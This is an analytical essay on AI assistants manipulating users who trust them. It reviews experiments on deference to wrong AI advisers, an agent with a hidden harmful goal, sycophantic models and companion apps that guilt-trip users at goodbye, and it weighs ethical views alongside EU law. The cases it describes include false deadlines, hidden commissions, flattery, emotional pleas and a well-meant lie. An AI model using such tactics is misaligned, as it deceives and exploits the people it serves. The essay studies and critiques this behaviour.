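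A defender of the harm-only view can condemn a good deal. Suppose a million people use the assistant, one in a thousand receives an invented deadline, and 60% of those thousand people buy the plan, losing 1.2 million euros between them. A company that could have foreseen this and didn't test for it is to blame for the risk, whether or not anyone trusted it. An assistant might be a risk even if it makes no false statements. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the training that makes assistants useful may also give them features that get past people's epistemic vigilance, without any intention to deceive. The defender can treat that as a hazard like any other. But if the insurer refunds everyone and the company knew it would, the defender has nothing left to condemn.

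On the aggravation view, trust can only make an existing wrong worse. Nobody lied, so the only possible wrong is the company's carelessness. Defenders of this view can say that it is worse to be careless towards people who trust you than towards people who don't, even when the results are the same. If the company wasn't careless, there was no wrong for trust to make worse.

On the separate-wrong view, someone can betray another person's trust without intending to manipulate them. An adviser who never opens his client's file isn't trying to manipulate her, but he fails to do what she trusts him to do. Likewise, a company that knows its users trust it, and has undertaken to check its assistant's advice, can betray them by not checking, even if the plan turns out to be useful. Lange goes further for assistants that express commitments. He thinks that if Clara's replies promise a constancy the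 company can't sustain, the company has misrepresented the relationship, whatever it intended. But nobody has abused the woman's trust, because nobody was using it.

That changes if the company finds out. Suppose an engineer notices the invented deadlines in March, and the managers leave them alone because sales are up and few people have complained. From then on they are using the users' trust, much as the adviser did. Lange similarly argues that training a model on people's satisfaction, an imperfect sign of what is good for them, is at first a failure of competence. It can become a failure of loyalty if the company knows that the measure is misleading and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement.

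A company might test its assistant thoroughly, submit its methods to outside review and still fail to catch the false deadlines. In that case, the woman has no wrongdoer to blame on any of the three views. She may feel betrayed by Clara, and Nguyen can say that this is an appropriate response to something she had stopped questioning, as it would be if a climbing rope broke. Once the company learns what happened, it should tell her that there was no deadline and help her get her money back. If it keeps quiet, it wrongs her by doing so.

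## Judging manipulative influence from an AI assistant

The woman bought the plan that Clara recommended without checking anything. If many people treat AI assistants this way, a company that wants to trick them will usually succeed, and there will be much to condemn on the harm-only view without appealing to betrayal. Recent experiments show that people defer readily. But some tactics also work on people who are on their guard, and lowered vigilance can't explain that.

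### How readily people defer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. Participants then had five short conversations about their answers with an AI adviser, which defended whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people changed their minds.

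In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, an adviser that had always been right changed 95% of minds, and one that had always been wrong changed 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students were not told the correct answers, and the two advisers changed 90% and 89% of minds, respectively.

Those last conversations were about the questions the students felt least sure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, was harder for the adviser, which had to talk people out of the correct answer they felt most sure of. Among students who got feedback, the adviser with a perfect record succeeded 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong succeeded 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

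Like the students without feedback, the woman has nobody to tell her after each answer whether Clara was right. She may not learn that the plan is useless until she makes a claim.

These students did resist some false answers. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the adviser changed the minds of students without feedback 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they were no warier of the wrong adviser afterwards. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, they checked the claim without drawing any conclusion about the speaker. Even feedback helped less than one might expect. In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still followed it.

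Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up and paid them nothing for being right, so the experiments measure how easily an assistant can talk people out of an answer, which isn't quite the same as deference. Much of the effect came from the assistant's arguments, not from people accepting whatever it told them. In the third experiment, 17% of students who received only a one-line message giving the supposedly correct answer changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Similarly, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct ones, and that little of this trust carried over from one task to the next.

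### Deference without trust

The adviser on the telephone needed eleven years to win the woman's confidence, but an AI assistant may not need any time at all. In their fourth experiment, with American adults, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with other participants who played the same role. When adviser and participant disagreed in a first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers 50%. After four correct answers, the AI persuaded 90%, which was not significantly higher. They conclude that trust in such systems starts high and is lost rather than gained.

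"Trust" here means something closer to deference, since people who have just met an adviser in an experiment can hardly think that it owes them much, and the instructions warned them that it might be wrong. If the same pattern held for purchases, trust would add little to the harm. Suppose a trick that sells a 2,000-euro plan works on 83% of new users and 90% of users with a long and happy record. The expected losses are 1,660 and 1,800 euros per user, so the record adds only 140 euros. The real difference could be much larger, because buying insurance is unlike answering a quiz and fourteen months of use is much longer than five conversations. But defenders of the harm-only view can't assume that long use makes people much easier to trick.

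The best evidence for the lowered-vigilance account comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 488 Americans sought advice from an AI agent on a topic such as managing money. The agent had a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing them towards high-risk decisions, and could choose from 17 manipulative tactics. Participants rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. After the agent's third reply, 238 of them began to see on-screen warnings that labelled the tactics, explained how they might be working and named the agent's hidden goal.

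People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. Their trust in the agent's good intentions was 5.02 out of 7 without the warnings and 3.51 with them. Ratings of its ethics and reliability fell more than ratings of its capability, so the warnings seem to have worked mainly by making people doubt its honesty. Since the warnings cut the agent's influence by almost four-fifths, that influence probably depended a good deal on people not suspecting its motives.

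Another possible explanation is that people who have just read that an agent is manipulating them report steady beliefs to avoid looking gullible. The warnings also didn't make most people combative. About 41% of the messages they sent offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives.

Flattery can lower vigilance by producing the trust that later tricks need. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and flattering them. They used 2,000 forum posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly and whose readers had judged that they had. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering assistant. Those who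 had the flattering one rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were keener to use it again.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the only tactic in an adviser's opening message that predicted success. They didn't assign the tactic at random, though, so flattery may have been more common in conversations that were going well.

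### Pressure that works on the wary

Some manipulative tactics do not depend on users being less wary. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, respond when users say goodbye. The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps, after only four exchanges of messages. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation, in 37.4% of cases on average. Their replies suggested that the user was leaving too early, hinted at something the user would miss, or complained of neglect. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for users' wellbeing, never did.

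To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a kind farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the bot pleaded that it existed only for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent about 15 times as many messages.

Curiosity kept people in the conversation after the hint of one more thing, while anger led them to write back after the other tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. Among those who wrote again, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. One participant told the bot, "You can't stop me". These people had noticed the pressure and answered it, as the target of emotional blackmail may do.

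In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at one more thing worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people easier to manipulate, but ten extra minutes with a new chatbot create little trust. De Freitas and colleagues accept that a long attachment might strengthen other tactics, such as guilt.

So the lowered-vigilance account explains tricks much better than it explains pressure. If an assistant uses pressure, we can't assume that it worked because the user trusted the assistant, and on the harm-only view, that trust may have added nothing.

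### Four cases

Suppose that each of these companies knows its users trust it. The assistants have also expressed enough concern for users' interests to have committed to honest advice, as Lange thinks long-term assistants do. The companion app may have committed to less.

- The paid recommendation: three insurance plans suit a user equally well. Clara recommends one because its insurer pays the company, which hides the payment.
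- The guilty goodbye: a companion app answers goodbyes with a plea not to abandon the character.
- The flattering assistant: Clara takes the user's side in every quarrel, and she keeps a subscription she would otherwise have cancelled. The company has noticed this pattern and leaves it alone.
- The healthy lie: a man keeps putting off a blood-pressure check. Clara tells him falsely that the clinic has only two appointments left this month, and he books one. The company earns nothing from this.

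| | Harm-only view | Aggravation view | Separate-wrong view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid recommendation** | No worse than the same hidden advert from a stranger, if the plans really are equal | Worse because she trusted the advice, provided that hiding the payment is wrong to begin with | A further wrong, because the company undertook to advise her on her needs |
| **Guilty goodbye** | Trivial for most users, possibly serious for lonely ones | Wrong from anyone, and worse from a trusted companion | A further wrong only if the company undertook to look after the user |
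| **Flattering assistant** | Bad for her finances, her judgement and the people she quarrels with | Worse from an adviser, provided that flattery is wrong to begin with | A further wrong, even if she enjoys it and loses nothing |
| **Healthy lie** | Possibly better because he trusted Clara, since the lie was more likely to help him | A wrong that his trust makes worse | Two wrongs, which the benefit to his health might outweigh |

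If manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does, the verdict on the paid recommendation depends on when the company recommends the paying insurer. If it always does so, and for one user in five that insurer's plan is 50 euros worse than the best alternative, the expected loss is 10 euros per recommendation. The company then imposes that risk even on users for whom the plan turns out to be as good as the best alternative. If it accepts payment only to break ties between equally good plans, users don't face this risk.

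Hiding the payment is less clearly wrong in itself. Supermarkets charge suppliers for the best shelves, and few shoppers would feel deceived if they found out, but those shoppers haven't asked the supermarket for advice. If the woman asks Clara which plan is best for her, the reply gives her the impression that it was based on her needs. That seems misleading because she asked for advice. The company could resolve the complaint by disclosing the commission in one sentence. If it won't, it presumably expects that some users would choose differently if they knew.

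The guilty goodbye is an awkward case for the separate-wrong view. A plea not to leave appeals to the user's kindness towards the character, much as Madoff relied on his victim's kindness, so it isn't obvious that anyone has abused her trust. The company may still have betrayed her, depending on what it promised. Replika, one of the five apps that produced these replies, advertises itself as "The AI companion who cares". A company that sells care has arguably promised not to exploit the people it says it cares about. A user who has chosen to talk to a jealous vampire in a horror story is in a different position, because she has asked for a character that objects when she leaves.

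Flattery may be allowed in bargaining, as Parmer holds, but no convention allows it when someone asks her assistant whether she was unfair to her sister. She wants to know the answer, and Clara's reply hides it. The sister also loses an apology she should have had. The harm-only view counts that loss directly. The company's betrayal of the user doesn't explain why the loss is bad for the sister, because the company had made no commitment to her.

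A defender of the harm-only view can also object to the healthy lie. If the man discovers that there were plenty of appointments, he may ignore the next warning, which could be true. Smith and colleagues found that participants trusted AI assistants in general less after learning of the agent's hidden aim, whether or not they had seen warnings. So a lie that helps the man may make many other people less willing to take good advice.

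But even if he never finds out, which would remove this objection, he was still lied to. Clara could have told him truthfully what untreated high blood pressure does. People who think the lie was justified because it may have saved his life can still agree that the company owes him an explanation afterwards.

### Small losses and many users

The woman lost 2,000 euros, which is enough for her to complain, hire a lawyer or at least tell her friends. A company with many users can take far more in total while taking too little from each user to give them a reason to do so. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, and the company steers 1% of them to a plan that costs 3 euros more than an equally good one. Those 100,000 people lose 300,000 euros in total. The telephone caller would have to cheat 150 people out of 2,000 euros each to take as much.

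To find out what trust added, we would need to know how many users would have bought the more expensive plan if they had treated the recommendation as an advertisement. If 0.4% would have bought it, the company would have received 120,000 euros anyway, and trust accounts for the other 180,000.

The harm-only view can add up these losses without having to judge the company as bad as the caller. Losing 2,000 euros can mean giving up a holiday or falling behind on rent, but few people would notice losing 3 euros. On this view, the company took the same sum but probably did less harm. On the separate-wrong view, what matters is that the company failed 100,000 people who relied on it for honest advice, though it failed each of them over a very small thing.

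The same arithmetic applies to time. In the companion study, the plea kept people about 26 seconds longer than a kind farewell did. An app that used the plea on a million goodbyes a day would take more than 7,000 hours of people's time daily, though each user would lose less than half a minute.

### A rule that requires harm

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group. A separate ban on exploiting people's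 age, disability or social or economic situation also applies only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely.

This condition fits the harm-only view, although lawmakers can have practical reasons for it, such as sparing regulators from pursuing every exaggerated advert. The ban applies whether or not the person trusted anyone. It would not cover the paid recommendation or the healthy lie, because neither is likely to cause significant harm. It would usually not cover the guilty goodbye either, though perhaps it would if the app knowingly used the plea on someone neglecting sleep or work to keep using it.

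The 3-euro plan is harder to classify. Nobody loses a significant sum, but the Act mentions harm to groups, and a regulator might argue that 300,000 euros is a significant loss to the 100,000 people together. A company would answer that a group is harmed significantly only if some of its members are. The Act's wording allows both readings.

European consumer law fills part of the gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer is available for only a very limited time to make the customer decide at once. The midnight deadline is exactly that. A consumer authority wouldn't have to show that the woman lost anything or that she trusted the caller. But the directive covers dealings between traders and consumers over products, so it would do little about an assistant that lies to someone to protect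 his health.

### Rules that do not

A duty of loyalty would apply to the paid recommendation. Erickson proposes that a conversational agent with a conflict of interest should disclose it, get rid of it or refuse to advise. If payday lenders fund a platform, for instance, its assistant would have to say so when a user asks about small-business loans. His test for disclosure is whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised by its owner's financial or political interests. He would also forbid companies to pursue engagement at the expense of users' wellbeing, which covers the guilty goodbye and probably the flattery, and neither rule requires proof that anyone lost money.

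Such a duty also has gaps. It mainly bans serving oneself at the client's expense, and in the healthy lie the company gains nothing. Someone might defend the lie as loyal because it served the man's best interests. To rule it out, lawmakers would have to add a duty of candour, which Lange includes in his account. A fiduciary duty also doesn't protect people outside the relationship, such as the sister. Nor does it protect someone who asks one question and never returns, if a single question is too little to make the company a fiduciary.

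Disclosure may also protect people less than one would hope. Smith and colleagues' warnings pointed to particular phrases and explained how each might be influencing the reader. A line about commission at the top of a message would be a much weaker warning. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier findings that disclosure can backfire, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

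AI developers have written rules too. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also rules out white lies. These rules apply whether or not anyone is harmed, so the healthy lie would break them even if it saved the man's life. The constitution also bars businesses that build products on Claude from having it manipulate users against those users' interests, for example through false urgency. This limit is closer to a harm condition because it refers to users' interests, but the harm need not be significant.

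The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say the company's models should not steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. They also say models should not flatter users and should avoid white lies as a form of dishonesty. A model can break these rules without harming the user.

The developers' rules are the broadest of those discussed here but have the least force. A model may not follow them. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in all 11 models they studied, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies can rewrite the rules whenever they like, and a user normally can't sue when an assistant breaks one. The rules also don't cover companion apps that run on other developers' models.

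### How anyone would find out

Users will seldom be able to report manipulation. Jones and colleagues had told the adviser that was always wrong to mislead students, but the students rated an honest mistake and a deliberate instruction to mislead as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Complaints would also single out the companies that manipulate most clumsily. In a fourth experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read the plea not to leave were much more likely than others to want to stop using the app and warn people about it. People rated the hint of one more thing, which had kept users longest, as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more likely to want to do either.

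A regulator could instead run its own tests. It could use the method from the study of goodbyes, since anyone can send an app 200 farewells and count the replies that press the user to stay. Two people who judged the replies independently agreed almost every time. But a goodbye is an easy moment to test, since the user has said that she wants to leave. Ordinary advice is much harder to judge. When two members of Smith's team labelled 100 of their agent's replies for manipulative tactics, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. The warnings in their experiment were possible only because the agent recorded its chosen tactic before writing each reply.

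A regulator who can't recognise manipulation from the conversation has to look at what the company knew and what it was paid. That evidence makes a violation easier to prove under a duty of loyalty than under Article 5. Commissions are recorded in contracts and invoices, and a company that tests which replies keep people subscribed has the results on file. To apply Article 5, the regulator must also show that the assistant impaired people's decisions and that significant harm was likely, which may require an experiment comparing users who received the recommendation with users who didn't.

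The remedy matters as much as the proof when each user has lost only 3 euros. Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but they apply only if the harm condition is met. Under a duty of loyalty, a court could order the company to give up its commissions, as the House of Lords ordered Boardman to give up his profit, and none of the 100,000 users would have to prove a loss. Returning the money might cost more than 3 euros per user, so the court would have to decide whether to credit their accounts or pay the money to someone else.
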